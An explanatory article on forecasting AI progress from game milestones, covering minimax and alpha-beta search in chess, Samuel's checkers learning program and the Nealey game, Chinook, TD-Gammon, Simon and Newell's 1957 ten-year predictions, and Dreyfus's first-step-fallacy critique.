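# Forecasting AI progress from game milestones, and the lesson of the AI winters

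## How game programs work and why they were taken as a measure of intelligence

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) progress from game milestones means using machines' results at checkers, chess, Go or a quiz show to predict how soon they will match people at other work. A game milestone is a publicly recognised first in machine play, such as the first win against a master or a world champion. AI researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s. According to a familiar account of the field's history, successes at games created hype, which led to promises nobody could keep, and funders withdrew their money, first in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Testing that account requires knowing roughly how game programs work, because a win is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that the program's method carries over to them.

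### Why chess

People treated chess as a test of mind long before there were computers to play it. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history whose title compares chess to the geneticists' fruit fly, begins with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. It beat opponents across Europe for decades with a human player hidden inside. A news item in Time's *Science* section mentioned an old saying that an inventor who could make a machine play chess would have little trouble making one that thinks. The item was about a real chess machine, which the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built in 1914. It played king and rook against a lone king and always forced mate. No thinking machine followed, and explicit rules are enough to play that ending.

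In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules and goal are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor too difficult. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. Finally, people generally suppose that good chess takes thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to grant that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". This last reason does not predict whether a strong program would show that machines think or that chess needs less thought than people had believed.

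In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, written for general readers, Shannon (1950) gave a further reason, which matters more for forecasting. He pointed out that a machine can play against a person, which gives "a clear measure of the machine's ability in this type of reasoning". His claim covers only the type of reasoning used in chess.

Shannon considered chess itself unimportant but wanted to use it as a way into other problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might result from such work, including ones for designing electrical filters, routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. He thought all of them possible "in the immediate future". He based this on the generality of the computer, since nobody had yet written a working chess program. Telephone routing and translation turned out to differ greatly in difficulty, and a reader in 1950 could not have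 learned from chess which was harder.

### Looking ahead and keeping score

A chess program works on a game tree, which contains all the sequences of moves and replies that can follow from a position. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. One move by one player is called a ply, a term that *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program.

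A machine that could follow every branch to the end of the game would need no judgement about chess, because every line ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and it could work backwards from those results to find the best first move. The full tree is far too big to search, so the program stops after a few plies and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who stands better without playing the game out.

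Shannon's sample formula gives each side nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that nothing else can outweigh its loss. Each side loses half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one isolated pawn where Black has none, and ten more legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = +2.5, an advantage worth two and a half pawns. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates.

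The program uses minimax to turn scores into a move. It chooses the move whose worst outcome is best, assuming that the opponent does the same from the other side. If White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, a search of two plies ends in nine positions. The last column below matches Shannon's illustration, and the other scores are arbitrary.

| White's move | Black's 1st reply | Black's 2nd reply | Black's 3rd reply | Worst for White |
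|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Move B could give White the highest score, +9, but only if Black replies badly. Black's best reply leaves White at −7. Move C could leave White at −6, while move A guarantees at least +1, so White plays A. A deeper search repeats this step from the last ply back to the first, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

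A program can misjudge a position if its search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the search ends just after White's queen has captured Black's, the formula shows White a queen ahead, although Black recaptures on the next move. Programmers therefore extend the search through exchanges until the position is quiet. Even then, the program may miss a disaster one ply past the last position it examined, a weakness called the horizon effect.

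### The size of the tree

With 38 legal moves a turn, a typical figure for chess, one move and one reply lead to 38 × 38 = 1,444 positions. After another move and reply, there are about 2.1 million. Ensmenger assumes that an average master game lasts 84 plies, which gives 38 to the power 84, or about 5 × 10^132 (the article mistakenly prints 10^134). Shannon, assuming about 30 legal moves and a 40-move game, arrived at 10^120. A program checking a million lines of play a second would need more than 10^100 years to work through even Shannon's smaller number. This exponential growth in possibilities as a search gets deeper or a problem larger is called combinatorial explosion.

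Alpha-beta pruning shrinks the search by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. In the example above, the program finishes with move A and finds that it is worth +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program need not score them. With C it can stop after the second reply. The program therefore evaluates six positions instead of nine. Marsland and Campbell (1982) explain in *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees* that alpha-beta always gives the same answer as full minimax.

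How much this saves depends on luck and good ordering, because a program can discard bad moves early only if it has already found a good one. If it tries the best move first at every point, the number of end positions for W moves a turn and D plies falls from W^D to W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For chess that means:

| Depth in plies | Plain minimax | Alpha-beta at its best |
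|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,444 | 75 |
| 4 | 2,085,136 | 2,887 |
| 6 | about 3.0 billion | 109,743 |
| 8 | about 4.3 trillion | about 4.2 million |

With pruning, a machine can therefore look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) estimates that each extra ply multiplies the computation by about six with pruning, compared with 38 without it. The computation still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly.

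### Every move or only the promising ones

Shannon distinguished two ways a chess program can limit its search. A Type A program searches every move to a fixed depth. A Type B program searches only promising moves and follows them until the position settles. To choose those moves, it needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer. One example is to examine checks, captures and threats closely.

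He expected a Type A program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations. Even at one microsecond each, which he considered very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move and still play weakly. Human masters consider far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while studying a position, and in one typical case the master examined 16 lines of play and 44 positions.

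Even so, according to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B for Type A in the early 1970s, after Chess 4.0, a program built on minimax and alpha-beta, won the American computer championship. Rules of thumb sometimes discard the most important move, and Marsland called this kind of pruning "error prone and dangerous". But Marsland also wrote that the typical program of 1986 searched exhaustively for the first few plies and selectively after that, and by 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, almost all the top programs searched selectively to some degree.

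How the machines won matters to a forecaster as much as the fact that they did. A strong Type B program would have suggested that somebody had captured part of a master's judgement, which might be useful elsewhere. The programs that succeeded owed most of their strength to speed and a scoring formula that applies only to chess. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. Hsu and colleagues were more hopeful about search as a general tool, and expected related techniques to help with network design and chemical modelling. Both views can be right, since a technique may work much better on problems that resemble a game tree than on others.

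### Two kinds of extrapolation

Within-task extrapolation means forecasting machines' future performance at a task from their past results at that task. Hsu and colleagues, who designed Deep Thought, the strongest chess machine of its day, made such a forecast in 1990. They knew that each extra ply of search had added about 200 points to a program's chess rating, and they planned a successor a thousand times faster. Searching one ply deeper takes six times as much computation, so a thousandfold speed-up adds nearly four plies, or about 800 points, which is the gain they projected. That would have put the new machine 500 points above the record rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and they thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

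IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. The forecast was right about the event but missed the date by five years. Some of the error came from the hardware, which arrived late and examined about 200 million positions a second instead of the planned billion. The rule of 200 points per ply may also have been too generous at that level. A 500-point rating lead should produce a lopsided win, but Deep Blue won only 3.5 to 2.5, though six games are too few to settle the question.

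Cross-task extrapolation means inferring from success at one task that machines will soon succeed at others. Kasparov gave an example in 1989, after winning a two-game match against Deep Thought. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He called that impossible. Because he tied the chess title to these other abilities, doubting that a machine could write the best plays meant doubting that it could beat the world champion. Eight years later he lost to a machine that could do none of these other things.

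To forecast progress on a single task, a forecaster needs a trend and some reason to think that whatever drives it, in this case faster chips, will continue. Forecasting progress on one task from results on another requires evidence that the same methods will work on both, which even a long record of chess results cannot provide.

### Winters and dates

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that everyone recognises one beginning in the late 1980s. Many accounts add an earlier winter, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes this, arguing that any cuts fell hardest on a few prominent laboratories while the wider AI community kept growing. If he is right, the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s cannot have caused a general collapse in the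 1970s, because there was none.

The main game milestones and funding events are these:

- 1962: Samuel's checkers program wins a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player.
- 1966: ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by US government agencies, issues a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up.
- 1967: Mac Hack, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, becomes the first program to beat a human in official tournament chess.
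- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on AI appears in Britain. In the United States, Congress bars ARPA, the defence agency that was the largest funder of early AI, from supporting work without direct military relevance.
- 1983: ARPA, by now renamed DARPA, launches Strategic Computing, a large programme with AI at its centre.
- Late 1980s: Funding falls sharply after a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow class of decisions.
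- 1988: Deep Thought beats the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament.
- 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov.
- 2011: IBM's Watson wins at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
- 2016: AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.

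## Samuel's checkers program and the belief that checkers was solved

Arthur Samuel, an engineer who joined IBM in 1949, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. A learning method might carry over to other tasks even where a formula for scoring positions could not, so his program is a fairer test than most chess programs of whether progress in a game predicts progress elsewhere. Its single win in 1962 was an early game milestone, and many writers came to treat it as proof that computers had mastered checkers.

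### How the program learned

Samuel had a first version of his checkers program running in 1952 and showed a learning version on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that normally looked at least three plies ahead, followed captures further, and chose its move by minimax. The program could learn in two ways.

In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with the scores its searches had produced. For example, if a three-ply search ended at a position stored from an earlier game, and that position's score came from another three-ply search, the program had in effect looked six plies ahead. It then stored the new score, so a later three-ply search that ended at the newly stored position could in effect look nine plies ahead.

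Samuel found that the program needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win, so a program that compares only wins and losses may never finish the game. He therefore shrank each score slightly for every ply between the position and the result, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one. After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a real improvement in the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated this version as "a rather better-than-average novice, but definitely not as an expert".

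His other method, generalisation, adjusted the evaluation function. The function was a weighted sum of 16 terms, such as mobility, which the program picked from Samuel's list of 38. A separate term for the difference in pieces kept a fixed weight, because it defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that if this term's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces more and more skilfully.

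To find better weights, the program saved its immediate score for a position and, on its next turn, compared it with the score from a full search of the new position. Samuel called the difference delta. The later score is usually more reliable because it takes in more of the game. A positive delta therefore suggests that the earlier score was too low, and that the terms that counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that counted against it less.

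The program made the change indirectly. For each term it kept a correlation C, a running average of how often the sign of the term's contribution matched the sign of delta. A match moved C towards +1 and a mismatch moved it towards −1:

new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

N was 16 early in learning and grew later. The program then set the weights from the correlations. If one term's correlation was at least n times another's, but less than n + 1 times, its weight became 2^n times as large.

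Here is one adjustment with invented numbers. The two sides have equal pieces, the program scores only mobility and control of the centre, and the largest permitted weight is 8. The program scores a position at +10, and on its next turn the search returns +16, so delta is +6. Mobility contributed positively, so its sign matches delta's, but control of the centre contributed negatively.

| Term | Value | Old weight | Old contribution | Old C | New C | New weight | New contribution |
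|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +2 | 8 | +16 | 0.40 | 0.4375 | 8 | +16 |
| Centre control | −3 | 2 | −6 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 1 | −3 |
| Total score | | | +10 | | | | +13 |

The ratio of the correlations rises from 2 to 3.5, so the ratio of the weights rises from 4 to 8. With the new weights, the program would have scored the original position at +13, closer to the +16 that the search found. In Samuel's first tests, about 20 moves per game led to changes of this kind.

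The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept the same ones. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments had led it into a dead end. After 28 games, people who saw it play described it as "a better-than-average player", although it could not win with two kings against one in a corner. Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

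Those scores measure the program against earlier versions of itself, so they show that it improved but not how good it was. Samuel's main claim in 1959 was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. This was a low standard, since he later described the programmer as "not a very good checker player".

### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing the collection *Computers and Thought*, asked Samuel for an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel looked for a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later built a much stronger program, tells this story in *One Jump Ahead* (1997). The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a long passage from the book.

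Nealey first won the Connecticut championship in 1966, four years after the game, although IBM's *Research News* had called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. No recognised master had ever won that event. Nealey called himself a master, but *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that he never rose above the class below master.

The game was level until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let the program get a king. Schaeffer's own program needed only an 11-ply search to find that this move lost by force. Samuel's program later blundered, and Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey nevertheless wrote that the machine had played the ending perfectly and that no human had given him such competition since 1954, but Schaeffer disagreed with nearly all of this.

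Nealey and the program played six more games by post the following year, of which Nealey won one and drew five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory for Nealey, which seems too strong. Each side won one of the seven games overall, which suggests that the program was about as good as Nealey when it had a minute or so per move.

The program did much worse against the best players. In 1965 it played Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Schaeffer and Lake report that it lost all eight games, four to each. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, gives a slightly different record against Hellman, with four losses by mail and a draw in one hurried game played in person. Neither version includes a win, and Samuel wrote that the program was still "unable to outplay checker masters".

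Treating the 1962 game as a measure of the program's skill was therefore a mistake, and readers could have avoided it at the time. One game is weak evidence of anyone's strength, especially in checkers, where good players usually draw and a win often depends on a single blunder. Samuel had also arranged the game to have a good one to publish. The rematch and the games against Hellman and Oldbury were far better evidence but attracted much less attention.

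### How people came to think checkers was finished

Schaeffer collected statements to show how the belief spread. In 1975 a writer in *Science News* said that computers could look all the way to the end of a game of checkers. Articles in *Horizon* in 1978 and *Omni* in 1979 called computers unbeatable at the game. Richard Restak wrote in *The Brain: The Last Frontier* (1979) that an improved version of Samuel's program was virtually unbeatable and had defeated champions who challenged it, but no such version existed.

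One of Schaeffer's examples is a forecast about calculating perfect play, which did not depend on how well Samuel's program played. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years. Checkers was eventually solved, but 32 years later than he predicted.

The error about Nealey has lasted longer than the belief that checkers was solved. *Samuel's Checkers Player*, in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning, still describes him as one of America's best players of the time. *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2007 Discover article about the actual solution of checkers, lists him as a master in a timeline.

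According to Schaeffer, the belief that Samuel had solved checkers drove researchers to chess for more than 25 years. In 1992 he asked an official of Canada's main science funding council why it had rejected his application to study AI through checkers, and the official began by asking, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is good evidence that the belief could cost a researcher money, but weaker evidence that it drove researchers away from checkers, because chess had attractions of its own, as Shannon's reasons for choosing it show. The case also differs from the usual account of an AI winter, in which funders leave because results disappoint them, since this funder seems to have refused because he thought the work had already succeeded.

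Some people kept working on checkers. At Duke University, Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott wrote a program that won an informal game against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in 1977, but lost the match with two losses and two draws. Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* in January 1980 that its programmers ranked it about tenth in the world.

### When computers did master checkers

Schaeffer and Lake distinguish three meanings of "solved". A game is publicly solved when the press believes it is, practically solved when a program plays better than any human, and provably solved when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play. Checkers was publicly solved in the 1960s, but it was not practically or provably solved until decades later.

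Schaeffer's team began work on their program, Chinook, in 1989. In 1992 it lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, the world champion, by four wins to two with 33 draws. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were drawn, and Tinsley then resigned the match and the title because of ill health. Chinook became champion without winning a game in the rematch, so the title was poor evidence that it was the stronger player. Its wider record was better evidence, because by 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against top opponents.

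Chinook's success also counted against one of Samuel's forecasts. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977), Samuel looked forward to a program that could beat all comers and said he still believed it would need some form of machine learning. But Chinook's programmers set the weights of its 25-part evaluation function by hand, after long discussions with a checkers expert. Its strength came from searching at least 19 plies on average, a library of 60,000 opening positions, and tables giving the correct result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion positions in all.

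Those tables were also the basis for the proof. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine individually. But to show that a player can at least draw, it is enough to find one good move at each of that player's turns, provided the proof covers every reply by the opponent. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that a proof might in the best case need only about a billion positions, if they could find the right ones. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build the tables, and forwards from the opening until the two met. In 1996 they expected a solution in the near future. The University of Alberta dates it to 29 April 2007, 45 years after Nealey's defeat. The game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

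### What Samuel claimed and what he forecast

Samuel did not share the public view of his program. Schaeffer and Lake report that he apologised in private letters for the trouble the misconception had caused, and admitted that he had no idea how to make the program good enough to compete with the world champion. He had been more hopeful in the late 1940s, when he planned to build a computer at the University of Illinois, write a checkers program and beat the next world champion, all within months. He later described this plan as naive in a talk about his career, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983).

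Samuel was also careful about what his learning method could do outside checkers. In 1959 he contrasted it with networks that might one day learn almost anything, which he thought were a long way off. His own method already worked, but someone had to reprogram it for each new task. He noted that many economically important problems lack the definite rules of a game. Still, he wrote that the principles were "of course, applicable to many other situations", and that such methods might eventually be economical to use on real-life problems.

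Samuel's broader forecasts went much further. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and, as he recalled in 1983, predicted that machines would outperform people in most forms of mental activity, without giving a date. In a 1964 article about the world of 1984, he predicted that computers would be 100 to 1,000 times faster and much cheaper, that small personal machines would be common, and that people would telephone abroad and hear the other speaker in translation. He also expected computers to learn from experience and converse freely by then.

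Samuel later judged that he had been about right on computer speed, size and cost, but "completely wrong" to expect a solution to learning and conversation within 20 years. He said his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as when he made them. Computers that converse freely arrived about four decades after 1984. His hardware forecasts continued a trend he could observe, but for learning he had mainly one successful game-playing program to go on.

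Samuel's program depended heavily on human help. Samuel supplied the rules, the goal and the list of features to measure, and by 1967 he was also training it on some 250,000 positions from expert games. He had wanted it to invent its own features, but in 1967 he wrote that this goal seemed as far off as it had in 1959. To apply the method to translation, a researcher would have had to know in advance what to measure in a sentence. Treating skill at checkers as general learning ability was therefore a separate mistake from overrating the Nealey game, and would have been a mistake even if the program had beaten Hellman.

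### The part that lasted

The idea of learning from the difference between successive evaluations did prove useful beyond checkers. Researchers now call it temporal-difference learning, and in 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton called Samuel's program its earliest and best-known use. In their obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990), John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum credited him with the best work done between 1949 and the late 1960s on making computers learn from experience.

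TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote in the early 1990s, demonstrated this clearly. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on learning by trial and reward, describes how it worked. TD-Gammon used a neural network in place of Samuel's list of weighted features. A neural network is a web of simple units whose connections start at random strengths. After each move in a game against itself, the program adjusted those strengths to bring its estimate of the chance of winning closer to its next estimate. At the end of the game it learned from the actual result, so it did not need a fixed term for pieces to keep its learning directed at winning.

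The first version of TD-Gammon had almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon. After about 300,000 games against itself, it matched the best existing programs, which relied heavily on expert knowledge. Tesauro then added expert features and some search, and a later version played at about the level of the best humans. More than 35 years after Samuel's first learning program ran, TD-Gammon combined his method of correcting evaluations with the kind of general-purpose network he had set aside in 1959 as impractical.

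## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions of 1957

A computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", presumably running Samuel's program, was part of the evidence for the best-known forecasts of early AI. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made them on 14 November 1957 in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His listeners used mathematics to help organisations with decisions such as how to schedule a factory. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who also worked at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version, predicted that within ten years:

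1. a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

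Simon and Newell also made a broader forecast without a date. They said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### The reasoning behind the forecasts

Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if people could state it in numbers and solve it by a known method that a computer had time to carry out. A problem could be ill-structured because its important facts were words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or because its goal was vague, as when someone tries to judge a school system. It could also have a clear goal but no practical method for reaching it. Simon and Newell thought most important decisions in organisations were ill-structured, and that computers had begun to solve such problems with heuristics.

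Simon and Newell warned their audience that successful examples were "still very few". The example they knew best was the Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw of RAND. It searched for proofs by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb. One rule, described in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was to compare the current expression with the goal and choose a step that reduced the difference. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

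| Forecast for 1967 | What machines had done by 1957 |
|---|---|
| World chess champion | Several programs knew the rudiments of chess |
| Important new theorem | The Logic Theorist had proved known theorems of elementary logic |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | The ILLIAC computer had composed counterpoint that one "competent judge" found interesting |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Researchers were using the Logic Theorist to predict how people solve logic problems |

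The speech also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another that designed small electric motors.

Simon and Newell seem to have argued that "intuition, insight, and learning" no longer belonged to humans alone, because programs were already using heuristics, as people do, on some tasks that had no practical guaranteed method. They apparently expected better heuristics and faster machines to improve the programs at those tasks. They also seem to have concluded that programs would eventually handle every other sort of ill-structured problem, because people rely on heuristics for those too.

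The chess, theorem and music predictions extrapolate from weak to excellent performance at the same task. The forecast about the whole range of human problems extrapolates from some tasks to others. The prediction about psychology differs from both kinds because it concerns what psychologists would choose to do.

Even the within-task forecasts rested on very few observations. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Neither program had a rating, and nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from two unrated programs playing on different boards. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues had a much better basis for a forecast, because they knew how many rating points each extra ply was worth, but the date they predicted was still wrong.

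Simon and Newell could not have relied on faster hardware either. Even with ideal pruning, a machine a hundred times faster could have searched only slightly more than one move further ahead for each side. The chess forecast therefore depended on somebody finding much better heuristics within ten years, and there was no record of how quickly heuristics improved.

The Logic Theorist was also weaker evidence for heuristics than it appeared. Dreyfus pointed out that the logician Hao Wang later wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics, so in this case an approach unlike human problem-solving worked better.

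Success at chess and formal logic was also no evidence that a machine could draft a sick-leave policy. Chess and logic are ill-structured only in that nobody has a practical method that guarantees the best answer. They have exact rules and clear goals, whereas the facts relevant to a sick-leave policy are described in words and people may disagree about its goal.

### How the claims grew

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the theorem and music predictions and wrote that these required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. They based this partly on their experience with a new chess program, which they described in another paper that year as good in the opening but not yet fully debugged.

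Other people soon made larger claims. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies until some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. People had similarly exaggerated what Samuel's program could do, but Newell and Simon, unlike Samuel, had encouraged high expectations themselves.

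Dreyfus accused them of keeping quiet about the program's defeats. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, defended Simon in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He considered the accusation unfounded and pointed out that the program that lost to the child was unfinished. This makes the defeat weaker evidence about what chess programs could achieve, but it also means the program was a poor basis for optimism in 1958.

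### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once, in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He sarcastically advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating "without a careful statement as to what is meant".

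In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) responded to a critic who, as they understood him, had called their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote them as answering that they had not defined the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

That reply made their position clear but harder to defend. If "learn" meant everything it means for a person, a program that picked its features from a list supplied by a human was a doubtful example of learning. Bellman's complaint about vague words applies far better to the forecast about the range of the human mind than to the chess prediction, since anyone can tell whether a machine has beaten the champion without defining thought. Bellman later followed the Principle of Optimism in his own ten-year forecast for checkers.

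### Dreyfus's report for RAND

The most detailed early criticism of the forecasts came from RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work. Dreyfus compared their research to alchemy, writing that the alchemists had such success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

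He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where early successes on easy cases gave way to unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition, he wrote, had stalled without any easy successes at the start. His explanation was that people have abilities that a step-by-step search lacks, and that the easy cases do not call for them. He described three:

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things without attending to them. Dreyfus quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through moves and replies. Dreyfus called these two stages "zeroing in" and "counting out", and said that programs could only count out.
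- **Telling the essential from the accidental** means seeing what matters in a problem before trying to solve it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor changes to an expression. But they had themselves sorted the 12 permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program started.
- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" asks for one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd and quite another when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos.

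For language, Dreyfus relied on an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. If "The box was in the pen" appears in a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that people know far too many such facts for anyone to list them for a machine.

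A defender of Simon could answer that the chess player had searched unconsciously before noticing the rook. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious search worked so well, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious calculation halfway through. His reply is suggestive but not decisive, because a brain or a computer might use one fast method to find promising moves and another method to check them. Papert objected more generally that introspection does not reveal how a machine must work to get the same result. He noted that a person looking at a blue sky sees no sign of the separate cells in the retina.

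The criticism of the planning program is stronger because it is based on how its programmers built it. Samuel's checkers program had a similar limitation, since he had supplied the features from which it learned. In both cases the programmers had done part of the thinking, and a forecaster who credited all of it to the machine would have overestimated how well the machine would do on a new task.

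Dreyfus concluded that programs could do well at mechanical association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and at simple formal tasks, in which he included checkers. He thought they would make only limited progress at complex formal tasks such as chess and Go, and that everyday activities in which the relevant facts are open-ended would need a different sort of computer. He cited Shannon, who also suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of machine.

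### The first-step fallacy

Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. In a remark that became well known, Dreyfus wrote in the report that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. A first success may be the start of a continuous path to the goal, or it may be on a path that stops well short of it. The first-step fallacy is to assume, without further evidence, that the path continues to the goal.

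The name "the fallacy of the first step" came from Bar-Hillel. He was using the image by 1958, when *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing* reports him saying he was not persuaded that John McCarthy had taken "even the first step" towards a program with common sense. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes a 1967 conference talk in which he explained the fallacy with a chess example. He said that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well cannot necessarily play the rest of the game well.

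In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) used the phrase "first step fallacy" and quoted another talk, in which Bar-Hillel argued that it is much easier to get from not doing something at all to doing it a little than from there to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this was too generous to AI researchers, since their supposed steps might be leading away from the goal.

The two versions of the fallacy imply different forecasts. If Bar-Hillel was right, researchers could reach the goal but would need much longer than they expected. If Dreyfus was right, more work of the same kind might never get them there. Chess fit Bar-Hillel's version, since programs kept improving by search until they beat the champion. His example of the opening moves also fits well, because a program can copy good opening moves from a book. But a forecaster can't use either version to determine which kind of path a particular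 project is on. Pointing out the fallacy shows a gap in an argument, but the argument's conclusion may still be true.

### The game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 report that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Less than two years later, Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI printed the moves with that quotation as the only comment.

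Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not predicted anything. The original passage supports him, since he went on to write that the world championship was "only two years away", a sarcastic reference to Simon's deadline. He was also a weak opponent. The blog post *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur.

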